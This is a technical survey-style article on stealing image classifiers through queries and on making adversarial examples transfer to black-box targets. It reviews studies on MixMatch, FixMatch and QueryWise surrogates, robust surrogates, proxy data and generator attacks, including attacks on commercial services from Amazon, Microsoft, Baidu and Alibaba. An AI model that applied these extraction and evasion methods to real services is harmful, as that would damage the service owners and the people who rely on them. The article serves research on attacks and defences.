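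A less faithful surrogate can be more useful. A surrogate that labels an image "light" when a exceeds 0.6 disagrees with the target on every image where a is between 0.5 and 0.6, but its slope points in the same direction as the target's. Any change large enough to cross both thresholds fools both networks.

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs usually have similar values. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on photographs and still respond differently to the unnatural changes that an attack makes.

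### Results on commercial services

Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, tested MixMatch on commercial services that classify the emotion in a photographed face. Against Microsoft's service, it raised fidelity by an average of 1.1 percentage points on one set of faces and 1.4 on another. Against Amazon's, it raised fidelity by an average of 5.9 points. They also measured adversarial fidelity on Amazon's service, which is the share of adversarial examples on which surrogate and target give the same class. These are the results for Amazon, using about 3,000 faces from a dataset called FER+:

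| Queries | Fidelity, ordinary training | Fidelity, MixMatch | Adversarial fidelity, ordinary training | Adversarial fidelity, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 41.41% ± 0.56 | 49.73% ± 1.42 | 18.16% ± 0.45 | 16.62% ± 0.74 |
| 512 | 48.09% ± 1.22 | 55.39% ± 1.40 | 16.49% ± 0.22 | 16.05% ± 1.20 |
| 1,024 | 53.84% ± 0.20 | 59.20% ± 1.15 | 17.26% ± 1.60 | 16.07% ± 0.67 |
| 2,048 | 59.66% ± 0.32 | 62.32% ± 0.16 | 18.59% ± 0.61 | 15.70% ± 1.07 |

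MixMatch roughly halved the number of queries needed for a given fidelity, but adversarial fidelity was lower with MixMatch in every row. The drops of 1.5 points at 256 queries and 2.9 points at 2,048 are each larger than the two spreads combined. The drops at 512 and 1,024 queries are within the spreads, so they could be chance. The results cover one service and one set of faces, so they are modest evidence that MixMatch lowers adversarial fidelity.

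On this service, a copy could become much closer on ordinary faces while becoming hardly any closer on altered ones. In the columns for ordinary training, going from 256 queries to the whole set raised fidelity from 41.41% to 63.20%, but adversarial fidelity only from 18.16% to 18.57%. Two other experiments in the same paper show a similar pattern. Both used ordinary training with 2,048 queries on a different set of faces, RAFDB. Fidelity was 57.07% in one and 45.94% in the other, yet adversarial fidelity was almost the same, at 21.29% and 21.33%.

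These measurements don't include Microsoft's service, probably because Microsoft had withdrawn it. The service's answers seem to come from a collection that other researchers recorded between 2020 and 2022, so there would be none for newly altered faces.

### What adversarial fidelity measures

The paper gives two inconsistent definitions of adversarial fidelity, one using adversarial examples built against the target and the other using examples built on the surrogate. Only the second is plausible for Amazon's service, because the attack the paper names, PGD, needs gradients that Amazon does not reveal. In that case, each surrogate was scored on its own adversarial examples, so the figures for the ordinary and MixMatch surrogates come from different altered images.

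Adversarial fidelity also differs from attack success rate. Suppose 100 examples all fool the surrogate. The target gives the same wrong class as the surrogate for 18 of them, a different wrong class for 30 and the right class for 52. Adversarial fidelity is 18%, but the attack success rate is 48%. If the counts for another surrogate were 16, 40 and 44, its adversarial fidelity would be lower, at 16%, but its success rate would be higher, at 56%. Liang and colleagues do not report success rates for these surrogates, so their results do not establish that MixMatch made attacks fail more often.

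All the values are low. Amazon's service has eight classes, so two networks with random outputs would agree on 12.5% of inputs.

Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the way MixMatch blends images. They argue that blending smooths the surrogate's decision boundary and so keeps the surrogate from learning the sharp bends in the target's boundary, which matter for adversarial examples. They did not test this explanation, for example by removing the blending.

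### Why MixMatch gained so little

With 256 queries, MixMatch added 8.3 points of fidelity against Amazon, far less than the 35 points that Jagielski and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues suggest that commercial services use far more complex networks than that earlier test, which they mistakenly say used "a one-layer fully-connected network". The CIFAR-10 test used a WideResNet-28-2, a convolutional network with 28 layers.

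The size of the unlabelled pool may explain part of the difference, since FER+ supplied about 3,000 images and CIFAR-10 supplied 50,000. It cannot be the whole reason, because MixMatch gained even less on Microsoft's service, where the pools had about 12,000 and 27,000 images. Facial expressions may be a poor fit for the method because there may be no gap between the classes for the boundary to move into. A slightly annoyed face, for example, may lie anywhere between calm and angry.

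### Choosing better queries

Liang and colleagues also tested whether choosing queries carefully would help. They used the K-center rule, which picks images unlike those already queried. Against Microsoft's service on one set of faces, it lowered fidelity by 0.3 to 1.4 points at every number of queries. On RAFDB, it lowered fidelity slightly with 1,024 and 2,048 queries and raised it slightly with more. Against Amazon, adversarial fidelity changed by no more than 1.3 points and fell in four of five comparisons. The researchers suggest that an early surrogate has learned too little about faces to guide the selection well, and that the attacker has used most of the queries by the time it improves.

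A more direct way to match a target on altered images is to query it with adversarial examples built on the surrogate. The researchers made these queries with PGD, using a limit of 4/255, and with CW, another standard attack. On Amazon's service with FER+, PGD queries raised ordinary fidelity by 3.4 points on average and CW queries by 5.6. On RAFDB the effect was mixed, and against a third service, Face++, fidelity mostly fell.

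The paper states that adversarial queries improved adversarial fidelity in all cases, but in its own table adversarial fidelity fell in seven of 24 comparisons. The six comparisons for Face++ on FER+ also look unreliable, because the ordinary surrogate's adversarial fidelity was exactly 14.46% at all three query counts, as might happen if it gave nearly every face the same class. Adversarial fidelity rose in 12 of the other 18. Changing the proportion of altered to unaltered queries produced no clear trend. Querying altered images probably helps a little, but less reliably than the paper claims.

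### Gradient similarity and smoothness

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) relate how well attacks transfer to two properties of the surrogate, its gradient similarity to the target model and its smoothness.

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's for the same image:

S = (∇ₓLₛ · ∇ₓLₜ) / (‖∇ₓLₛ‖ · ‖∇ₓLₜ‖)

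Here Lₛ and Lₜ are the two networks' losses. S is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, as in the two-pixel example.

Smoothness describes how slowly the gradient changes as the image changes. The gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image, so if the loss surface curves sharply, the direction that first raises the loss may stop doing so a short distance away. The researchers measure curvature by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and a smaller σ means a smoother network. Treating the surface as flat gives an error of at most about σ‖δ‖²/2 for a change δ, so doubling the size of the change quadruples this bound. Smoothness should therefore matter more when the attacker can make larger changes to the image.

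### The lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues combine these properties in a theorem that guarantees a minimum probability of transfer. A transfer counts only if both networks classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. The proof starts from certainty and subtracts the probability that each of these conditions fails. The hardest to limit is the chance that the altered image does not fool the target, and this depends on how far apart the two gradient directions are. The bound derived in the proof is

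P ≥ 1 − α − γ − [ε(1 + α) − (1 − α)(cₛ − ε√(2 − 2S))] / (ε − cₜ)

The fooling probability on the surrogate is at least 1 − α, and γ is the two networks' combined error rate on unaltered images. Here ε limits the total change to an image, not the change to each pixel. The constants cₛ and cₜ describe how far a change must go along each network's gradient to alter its answer, with an allowance for curvature. A smoother surrogate has a larger cₛ, which raises the bound. The term √(2 − 2S) is the distance between the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1.

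Suppose the attack fools the surrogate 90% of the time, the combined error is 0.1, ε is 1 and the target's constant cₜ is 0. The surrogate's constant cₛ cannot exceed ε, so its most favourable value is 1. The bound is then

P ≥ 0.6 − 0.9√(2 − 2S)

With identical gradients, the theorem guarantees that attacks transfer at least 60% of the time. At S = 0.9 the guarantee is only 20%, and below about S = 0.78 the lower bound is negative, so there is no guarantee.

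Real networks are far from these values. In the theorem, S is the lowest similarity on any image. When Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate with an ordinary VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, even the average similarity was only 0.141. Attacks between these two architectures still succeeded 71.4% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying properties that should help an attack, but not for predicting how often it will work.

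The better evidence that gradient similarity and smoothness matter is statistical. The researchers trained many CIFAR-10 surrogates in different ways and used them to attack four targets with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Across the targets, attack success had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.88 with gradient similarity, 0.58 to 0.70 with smoothness, and −0.10 to 0.13 with the surrogate's accuracy. As the limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation with smoothness grew stronger and the correlation with gradient similarity grew weaker, as expected from the curvature argument.

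The surrogates' accuracies were all fairly high and varied little, which partly explains the weak correlation with accuracy. The result comes from comparing good classifiers with each other, so it does not mean that a very poor one would do just as well.

### Better classifiers that make worse surrogates

Semi-supervised methods rely heavily on augmentation, and Zhang and colleagues found that several common kinds reduce transfer. They tested four:

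- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and blends the labels in proportion.
- Cutout masks a patch and leaves the label unchanged.
- Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged but moves some of the label's probability to the other classes.

Each of the four augmentations had a mild and a strong setting. For Mixup and CutMix, the setting was the probability of applying it, 0.1 or 0.9. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the attack success rate, averaged over four targets at a limit of 8/255. Without any of the four augmentations, accuracy was 94.40% and the success rate was 81.1%.

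| Augmentation | Mild setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 95.04% / 59.9% | 96.13% / 33.5% |
| CutMix | 95.45% / 48.1% | 95.93% / 19.1% |
| Cutout | 95.09% / 80.3% | 95.79% / 65.4% |
| Label smoothing | 94.84% / 50.4% | 94.35% / 52.9% |

Strong Mixup produced the most accurate classifier in the table, but it cut the success rate by more than half. Mild Cutout, the exception, made almost no difference at 8/255. At 16/255, its success rate was 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than with no augmentation against all four targets, which is within the variation between runs.

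A surrogate's attacks can also become far more successful with the same architecture and similar accuracy. The researchers combined two techniques that make a network smoother. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, and the other technique penalises steep slopes in the network's scores. The combined surrogate had 95.16% accuracy, about the same as the one trained with mild Mixup, but its attack success rate was 98.4%, compared with 59.9% for mild Mixup.

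In a comparison of two vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, the usual version classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, and its adversarial examples fooled six target models 38.9% of the time on average. A version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation and without the usual augmentations classified only 80.2% of images correctly, but its examples fooled the targets 60.6% of the time.

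The augmentation results also held against commercial image classifiers. With a limit of 16/255, examples from an ordinary surrogate fooled Baidu's service 53.8% of the time and Alibaba's 52.2%. Training the surrogate with Mixup lowered these rates to 39.6% and 33.8%. All the rates were low against Amazon's classifier, so the differences were small.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to lower gradient similarity. A surrogate trained on blended images learns from different data than a target trained on ordinary ones, so the two respond to different features. Methods that alter the labels did the most harm, and Cutout, which alters only the image, did the least. Average gradient similarity to the ordinary VGG16 target was 0.103 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing and about 0.035 with Mixup or CutMix.

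Using the same augmentation as the target does not necessarily help an attacker. When the surrogate and target were both trained with Mixup, their gradient similarity was 0.160, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate and the Mixup target. But the attack succeeded only 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary surrogate, presumably because Mixup has some other effect, such as lowering smoothness.

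These measurements also complicate Liang and colleagues' explanation of why MixMatch lowered adversarial fidelity. They blame excessive smoothness, but Mixup mostly made networks less smooth in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Liang and colleagues use the word for the shape of the decision boundary, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the curvature of the loss around an image. Both groups could be right, but Liang and colleagues did not measure smoothness.

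### What this implies for MixMatch and FixMatch

MixMatch relies on Mixup, while FixMatch uses Cutout and does not blend labels. If Zhang and colleagues' results also apply to these methods, a surrogate trained with FixMatch should be a better source of attacks than one trained with MixMatch to the same fidelity.

This is only an inference, because their surrogates were trained on fully labelled datasets, not on pseudo-labels. FixMatch also changes colours and contrast, which their experiments did not cover. And augmentation has benefits in semi-supervised learning that it lacks with full labels. MixMatch, for example, is much less accurate without Mixup, and an inaccurate surrogate might be worse for attacks regardless of its gradients.

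Augmentation has the opposite effect when the attacker uses it to build adversarial examples rather than to train the surrogate. In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) averaged the surrogate's gradient over several altered copies of each image, which keeps the adversarial example from depending on one network's quirks. Against ImageNet targets trained to resist attacks, their best combination of alterations succeeded 91.8% of the time on average, compared with at most 82.5% for earlier methods.

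### Why success still rose with similarity in *SemiAdv*

In *SemiAdv*, the attack success rate rose steadily with the surrogate's similarity to the target, which at first sight supports the usual argument.

This finding is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results because the two studies varied different things. *SemiAdv* trained all its surrogates in the same MixMatch-like way and changed only the number of queries. A surrogate that agrees with its target on only half of all images, as these did on CIFAR-10 with 100 queries, has not yet learned to tell the classes apart reliably. With more labels, it learns features that the target also uses, which raises similarity and brings the gradients closer together. Zhang and colleagues instead compared training methods among surrogates that had already learned the classes. Two networks that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least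 90% of them, so fidelity could vary only slightly, while gradients could still differ greatly.

Higher fidelity seems to help while the surrogate is a poor copy, and the training method seems to matter more once the copy is good. Nobody has measured at what fidelity this shift happens. *SemiAdv* might also have had higher success rates at the same similarity with less blending.

Liang and colleagues' results are harder to explain. Their ordinary surrogates also differed only in the number of queries, but adversarial fidelity stayed flat while fidelity rose by 22 points. This may be because the studies used different measures. *SemiAdv* counted any wrong answer as a success, while adversarial fidelity requires the same answer from both networks. Another possibility is that the altered faces rarely fooled Amazon's service, leaving nothing for higher fidelity to improve.

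### Robust surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attack, or "robust", by generating adversarial examples throughout training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. Researchers disagree about whether a robust network is also a good surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues found that a little adversarial training helps and a lot hurts. With a limit of 8/255, they measured these success rates against commercial services:

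| Surrogate | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| Mildly robust | 38.2% | 35.0% |
| Strongly robust | 22.2% | 15.6% |

Their explanation is that mild adversarial training makes a network much smoother while only slightly reducing gradient similarity. Training against larger changes adds little smoothness and reduces similarity further.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, a paper from December 2025, conclude that robust surrogates are better in general. They built adversarial examples on four ImageNet architectures, each in an ordinary and a robust version, and tried them on eight larger architectures, also in both versions. The targets' average accuracy fell as follows, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks:

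| Target | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

The robust surrogates produced better attacks against both kinds of target, and the difference was very large when the target was robust too. The researchers suggest that robust networks rely on the shapes of objects, which other networks also use, while ordinary networks rely more on fine texture. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels influenced a few networks' outputs, so it is suggestive at best. However, the ordinary surrogate was sometimes better when it and the target belonged to the same family of architectures. Adversarial examples from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while those from the robust version reduced it to 12.0%.

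Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026; first appeared November 2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, report no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and transfer. They used each of ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from the least to the most robust, to attack other defended networks, so the result covers only defended models. For nine attack methods, the correlation between robustness and success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate positive or negative effect.

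The real conflict with Awad and colleagues is in Fenaux and colleagues' main experiment, which compared defended and undefended surrogates. These are the targets' error rates, averaged over the nine attacks, with the range for three defended surrogates:

| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 19.4–21.3% |
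| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% |

Both studies found that a robust surrogate works better against a robust target, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' earlier results. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 target, attacks from a surrogate trained in the same way succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 22.5% for an ordinary surrogate. The two studies differ on ordinary targets. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates were far worse against them, while Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates were somewhat better.

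Fenaux and colleagues' results with one attack, LGV, suggest that the robust training itself was the obstacle. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before building adversarial examples. The examples it built from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate raised undefended targets' error rate to 95.5%. The researchers believe that the extra training undoes the surrogate's defence.

The strength of the training may explain the conflict. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks against changes of only 2/255 and then attacked with changes of 16/255. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended networks from a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their resistance to changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and attacked with those same limits. By Zhang and colleagues' account, robustness should help most when mild training is combined with a large attack limit,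 because smoothness matters more for larger changes. Strong training combined with a small limit should have the reverse effect. This explanation is an inference from three separate studies, which also used different networks and attack methods.

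## What happens when the attacker's images differ from the target's training images?

Most of the attackers described so far had images from the same source as the target's training data. Someone attacking a commercial service rarely has those and must use other images, called proxy data. For example, an attacker copying a hospital's scan classifier might use public scans from elsewhere. Semi-supervised training is less dependable with proxy data. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, found that FixMatch made a surrogate of a medical classifier slightly worse, while a method they designed for proxy data made it slightly better.

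### Why a confidence threshold can fail on proxy data

A confidence threshold helps only if confident predictions are usually right. *C-Score* (2026) warns that confidence can become unreliable when the unlabelled images come from a different source than the labelled ones. A classifier has to divide all its probability among its classes, whatever the image shows. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier images of random pixels, and for 59% of them it put more than 90% of its probability on one class. Halving the classifier's scores before the softmax brought that share close to zero, but it also raised the share of real CIFAR-10 test images below the 90% threshold from 4.7% to 15.9%.

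The target can also assign unfamiliar images to only a few of its classes. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) generated images to query a CIFAR-10 classifier, which assigned very few of the early images to three of its ten classes. The imbalance then carries over to the pseudo-labels, as in Jindal and colleagues' experiments.

The images that pass the threshold are also easy ones, far from the surrogate's decision boundary. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, argue that a surrogate learns little from such images about how the target classifies, especially when the target returns only hard labels. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes a way to use the images that selection rules discard.

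### How QueryWise works

Raj and colleagues' method, QueryWise, is meant to handle unreliable pseudo-labels and imbalanced classes. Their main target, RadFormer, is a model for detecting gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The attacker had 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos and queried the target on 5,000 of those frames, receiving hard labels.

The attacker first trains an ordinary surrogate, called the anchor, on the queried frames alone. The anchor then stays fixed while the attacker trains the final surrogate, called the student, on queried and unqueried frames together. A third network, the teacher, starts as a copy of the anchor and slowly follows the student. After each batch its weights change as follows:

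θₜ ← 0.999 · θₜ + 0.001 · θₛ

Here θₜ stands for the teacher's weights and θₛ for the student's. One misleading batch barely changes the teacher, which should limit confirmation bias.

On queried frames, the target's hard labels make up 60% of the student's loss, and the other 40% pulls the student's probabilities towards the anchor's. On unqueried frames, the student learns to match the teacher's and the anchor's probabilities equally, but only if the anchor gives one class a probability above 0.95.

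QueryWise takes soft pseudo-labels from a fixed anchor model, whereas FixMatch takes hard pseudo-labels from the network it is training. Soft labels keep some information about which classes look alike. Because the anchor never changes, the student's growing confidence cannot add more frames to the training set. This prevents one kind of self-reinforcing error, but most frames that the anchor classifies with low confidence are never used for training.

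QueryWise corrects for unequal classes with logit adjustment, which adds an offset to each of the student's scores while the student trains on the queried frames. In the usual version, the offset is the logarithm of the class's share of the labels. If 80% of the labels are "benign" and 5% are "malignant", the offsets are −0.22 and −3.00, and the student has to raise its "malignant" score by an extra 2.77 to make up the difference. The offsets are removed at test time, so the student then predicts the rare class more readily.

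### How well QueryWise copied its targets

The paper does not state the size of the gallbladder test set. However, every fidelity and accuracy figure for the surrogates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 122, and no smaller total fits. These are the results for a surrogate with the ResNet50 architecture:

| Choice of queries | Training | Fidelity | Matching images out of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
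| Random | Queried frames only | 71.31% | 87 |
| Random | FixMatch | 66.39% | 81 |
| Random | QueryWise | 74.59% | 91 |
| K-center | Queried frames only | 68.85% | 84 |
| K-center | QueryWise | 80.33% | 98 |

With random queries, the surrogate trained with FixMatch matched the target on six fewer images than the one trained without unlabelled frames, and the one trained with QueryWise matched it on four more. Both differences could be due to chance, because a different set of 122 images would typically shift each fidelity score by about four percentage points, or five images. The gain of 14 images with K-center queries is more convincing. QueryWise also improved fidelity with three other surrogate architectures, by one, six and three images, though most of these gains were small.

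On a second target, which detects COVID-19 in lung ultrasound, QueryWise raised fidelity from 70.59% to 71.22%, but accuracy fell from 65.97% to 63.87%. The percentages suggest a test set of 476 images. If so, fidelity rose by three images.

The evidence for QueryWise is stronger for classifiers of ordinary pictures, which have much larger test sets. With 5,000 hard-label queries, QueryWise raised fidelity in 10 of 12 comparisons across six targets. On CIFAR-10 with random queries, fidelity rose from 66.66% to 73.62%. Raj and colleagues did not include FixMatch in these comparisons, so its poor result is based only on 122 gallbladder scans.

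The gallbladder frames were also fairly similar to the target's training data, since both collections came largely from the same research group. The unqueried frames came from the same videos as the queried ones, which probably made them easier to pseudo-label.

The study measures how well the surrogate copies the target but includes no adversarial examples, so it does not show whether QueryWise produces surrogates that are better for creating attacks. The closest evidence is Liang and colleagues' test on Amazon's emotion classifier, where MixMatch raised fidelity but not adversarial fidelity.

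### Does the target contribute anything besides labels?

Shafran and colleagues argue that having the right images matters more than how the attacker chooses queries, and that the target mostly just labels those images. Their CIFAR-10 target was 95.54% accurate. A surrogate trained on the target's answers for a random tenth of the target's training images was 79.21% accurate, and using half of the training images raised this to 92.09%.

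The attacker could then use other images, such as house numbers or random pixels, for the rest of a 50,000-query budget. The extra queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training images, but by no more than 1.4% for one with half of them.

The researchers also trained surrogates on the same images with three kinds of label: the target's soft labels, its hard labels and the dataset's own labels. The surrogates were about equally accurate and generally learned at the same speed. The target's hard labels were probably almost identical to the dataset's, as in Jagielski and colleagues' experiment, so the finding that soft labels hardly helped is better evidence for the argument.

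Soft labels helped more when the attacker had fewer of the target's training images. With 1% of the training images and random pixels for the remaining queries, soft labels raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10% of the training images, they raised it only from 81.31% to 82.56%. This fits the ActiveThief results, in which soft labels helped a lot when the attacker queried with ImageNet photographs.

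Queries on unfamiliar images are useful only if the target's predictions for them reveal something about how it classifies familiar ones. To test this, Shafran and colleagues altered a target to return misleading predictions whenever its confidence was low. It found the nearest of 50 reference points, five for each class, and returned a made-up prediction for a class other than that point's. Similar images got similar predictions, so the false boundaries looked real to an attacker. The extra queries on unfamiliar images then lost most of their value, and some attackers did worse with them than without them. The alteration also reduced the target's own accuracy, from 95.5% to 84.1% at a confidence threshold of 0.90.

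The paper also questions whether copying saves money. It estimates that commercial labelling of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would cost up to $2,400. An attack that needs 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012.

### A poor classifier can still be a good source of attacks

Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy, which matters to a thief who wants a cheap classifier. Their results suggest that an attacker who wants adversarial examples that transfer to the target may gain little from querying it if they have plenty of labelled images like its training images. But the results do not show that an attacker without such images will fail, because a surrogate can be a poor classifier and still produce effective adversarial examples.

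In *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the attacker trained a surrogate entirely on generated images. After 60,000 queries, the surrogate classified only 61.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its adversarial examples fooled the target 98.0% of the time. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255, and the researchers attacked only images that the target had classified correctly. An older method, DFME, fooled the target 97.8% of the time with a surrogate that was only 43.9% accurate. It needed many more queries, though the paper gives the number as 4 million in one place and 400 million in another.

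These success rates are unusually high, perhaps partly because both surrogate and target were ResNets, and adversarial examples often transfer between similar architectures. Training also gave extra weight to images whose adversarial versions received the same class from both networks, but removing this weighting lowered success only from 99.26% to 97.34% in a test with more queries. On house numbers, the method's best hard-label result was 76.37%, even with 250,000 queries. The finding shows that attacks can transfer even when the surrogate's accuracy is low, but other targets may be much harder to fool.

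### Hidden assumptions in studies of transfer

Many studies of transfer implicitly give the attacker the target's training images. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, list 18 attack methods and find that researchers tested nearly all of them with surrogates and targets that shared both training data and classes, neither of which an outsider would normally know.

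To see how much this helps, they collected photographs from Flickr and Google and trained groups of surrogates on up to 25 classes. They used each group to train a generator of adversarial changes, which they tried on standard ImageNet classifiers without making any queries. They then repeated the attack with surrogates trained on ImageNet itself. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost:

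| Surrogates | Collected photographs, 14 classes | Collected photographs, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, ResNet-18 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

The attack was 4 to 14 points stronger when the surrogates shared the target's data and classes than with the 24-class surrogates. Some of this advantage may come from having far more classes and images rather than from the overlap. With only two classes, the first group of surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy by 33.63 points, 20 fewer than with 24. Published success rates therefore probably overstate what an outsider could achieve, but the attack still lowered accuracy substantially without shared data.

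*SemiAdv* also gave its attacker images from the same dataset as the target's, so its success rates may well be lower with proxy data.

### Generating images instead of collecting them

An attacker with no suitable images can train a generator network to make them, as in DaST. DFME, from 2021, trains the generator to produce images for which the surrogate and target give different outputs. This requires the target's gradients, which the attacker has to estimate with extra queries. Sanyal and colleagues avoid these queries by using the surrogate's gradients instead.

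The method also trains the generator to spread its images evenly across the classes. It averages the surrogate's probabilities over a batch and rewards high entropy in that average. With three classes, an average of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.64, while equal probabilities have the maximum, 1.10. Each image can still clearly belong to one class, as long as the batch covers them all. Adding this entropy reward raised the surrogate's accuracy by about 6 points.

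Zhang and colleagues use a similar term, and removing it lowered their CIFAR-10 success rate from 99.26% to 93.78%, more than removing either of the other two terms they tested. Their generator learns to make images that the surrogate assigns to randomly chosen classes. This takes no queries, so the attacker queries the target only on the finished images. They also attacked the example digit classifier on Microsoft's Azure platform and fooled it 100% of the time after 9,200 queries. DaST had needed 20 million queries against the same classifier.

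Real photographs can make a generator more effective even if their subjects differ from those in the target's training images. Sun and colleagues trained a generator on 4,000 photographs of birds or of places to produce similar images close to the surrogate's decision boundary. With hard labels and the photographs of places, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 target 75.00% of the time, compared with 16.86% for an attack using a surrogate trained directly on the target's answers for the same photographs. The comparison is uneven because the attack with the generator also required the target to label the generated images.

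Sun and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 10.16% when they trained the generator without the photographs or the loss terms that control where its images fall relative to the target's classes. Training it to imitate the photographs raised the rate to 24.73%. Adding a loss term for either closeness to the decision boundary or variety within each class raised it to between 46% and 50%. The full method used both terms.

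In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) question whether generators are worth the effort. Their method, E3, queries the target with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, favouring classes whose names are close in meaning to the target's class names. The attacker therefore needs to know those names, and must also get soft labels from the target.

E3 flattens those soft labels so that differences between unlikely classes count for more. The calculation is equivalent to the one Jagielski and colleagues used on ImageNet, but with a temperature of 1,000 instead of 1.5. It gives exactly the probabilities the target would have produced at that temperature, even though the attacker never sees the target's scores.

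The table compares methods for copying targets trained on CIFAR-10. Every target was a ResNet-34 except the one attacked with ZSDB3KD, another generator method from 2021, which was a ResNet-18.

| Method | Images the attacker starts with | Labels | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSDB3KD | None | Hard | 4 billion | 50.18% |
| DFME, as quoted by Sanyal and colleagues | None | Soft | 20 million | 88.10% |
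| DFME, as rerun by Zhu and colleagues | None | Soft | 20 million | 31.18% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Computer-drawn shapes | Hard | 8 million | 84.51% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Photographs from 40 unrelated classes | Hard | 8 million | 92.06% |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Hard | 60,000 | 61.9% |
| E3 | ImageNet photographs | Soft | 100,000 | 94.01% |

The two DFME figures differ by 57 points, even though the number of queries and the type of target were the same. Generator methods are evidently hard to reproduce, so their ranking is uncertain. The advantage of real photographs is clearer, because Sanyal and colleagues gained 7.5 points by replacing the drawn shapes with photographs in the same attack.

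Matching class names contributed little to E3's result, since choosing ImageNet photographs at random lowered accuracy by only 0.37 points. ImageNet contains many pictures of cats, dogs and lorries, which are among CIFAR-10's classes, so E3's success is compatible with Shafran and colleagues' argument. For everyday objects, anyone can download images similar to the target's training images. Public collections of medical scans are far smaller, and with 5,000 hard-label queries, Raj and colleagues' best gallbladder surrogate still disagreed with its target on 24 of 122 images.

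## When is a trained surrogate better than the other ways to attack a black box?

Training a surrogate makes most sense for an attacker who wants to alter more than a few images and cannot download a network that performs a task similar to the target's. The alternatives are to search for each adversarial example by querying the target, use a public pretrained network as the surrogate, or combine a surrogate with a search.

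| Attack | Queries | Answers used | What the attacker needs | If an example fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained surrogate | Hundreds or thousands, once | Hard or soft labels | Many unlabelled images | Improve the surrogate |
| Search | Hundreds or thousands per image | Hard or soft labels | Only the image to alter | Keep searching |
| Public network | None | None | A network with related training | Try another network |
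| Surrogate and search | Fewer per image than a search alone | Hard or soft labels | A public or trained network | Keep searching |

### Searching with queries alone

Hard labels give a search very little information, because most small changes to an image don't change the target's label. Ray search methods pick a direction in which to change the image and measure how far the image must move before the label changes. Each query halves the range in which that distance can lie, so ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. The attacker then tilts the direction slightly to look for a shorter distance.

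Remeasuring the distance for every tilt would take about ten more queries each time. Sign-OPT, one of the attacks in *SemiAdv*'s comparison, uses one query per tilt. It moves the image by the old distance in the new direction and checks whether the target misclassifies the result. If so, the new direction is better.

This saves queries but makes each estimate crude. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the average cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients of the distance. For an image with d inputs and q queries, it is very close to √(2q/(πd)). With 100 queries, the similarity is about 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and only 0.02 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

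### The break-even point

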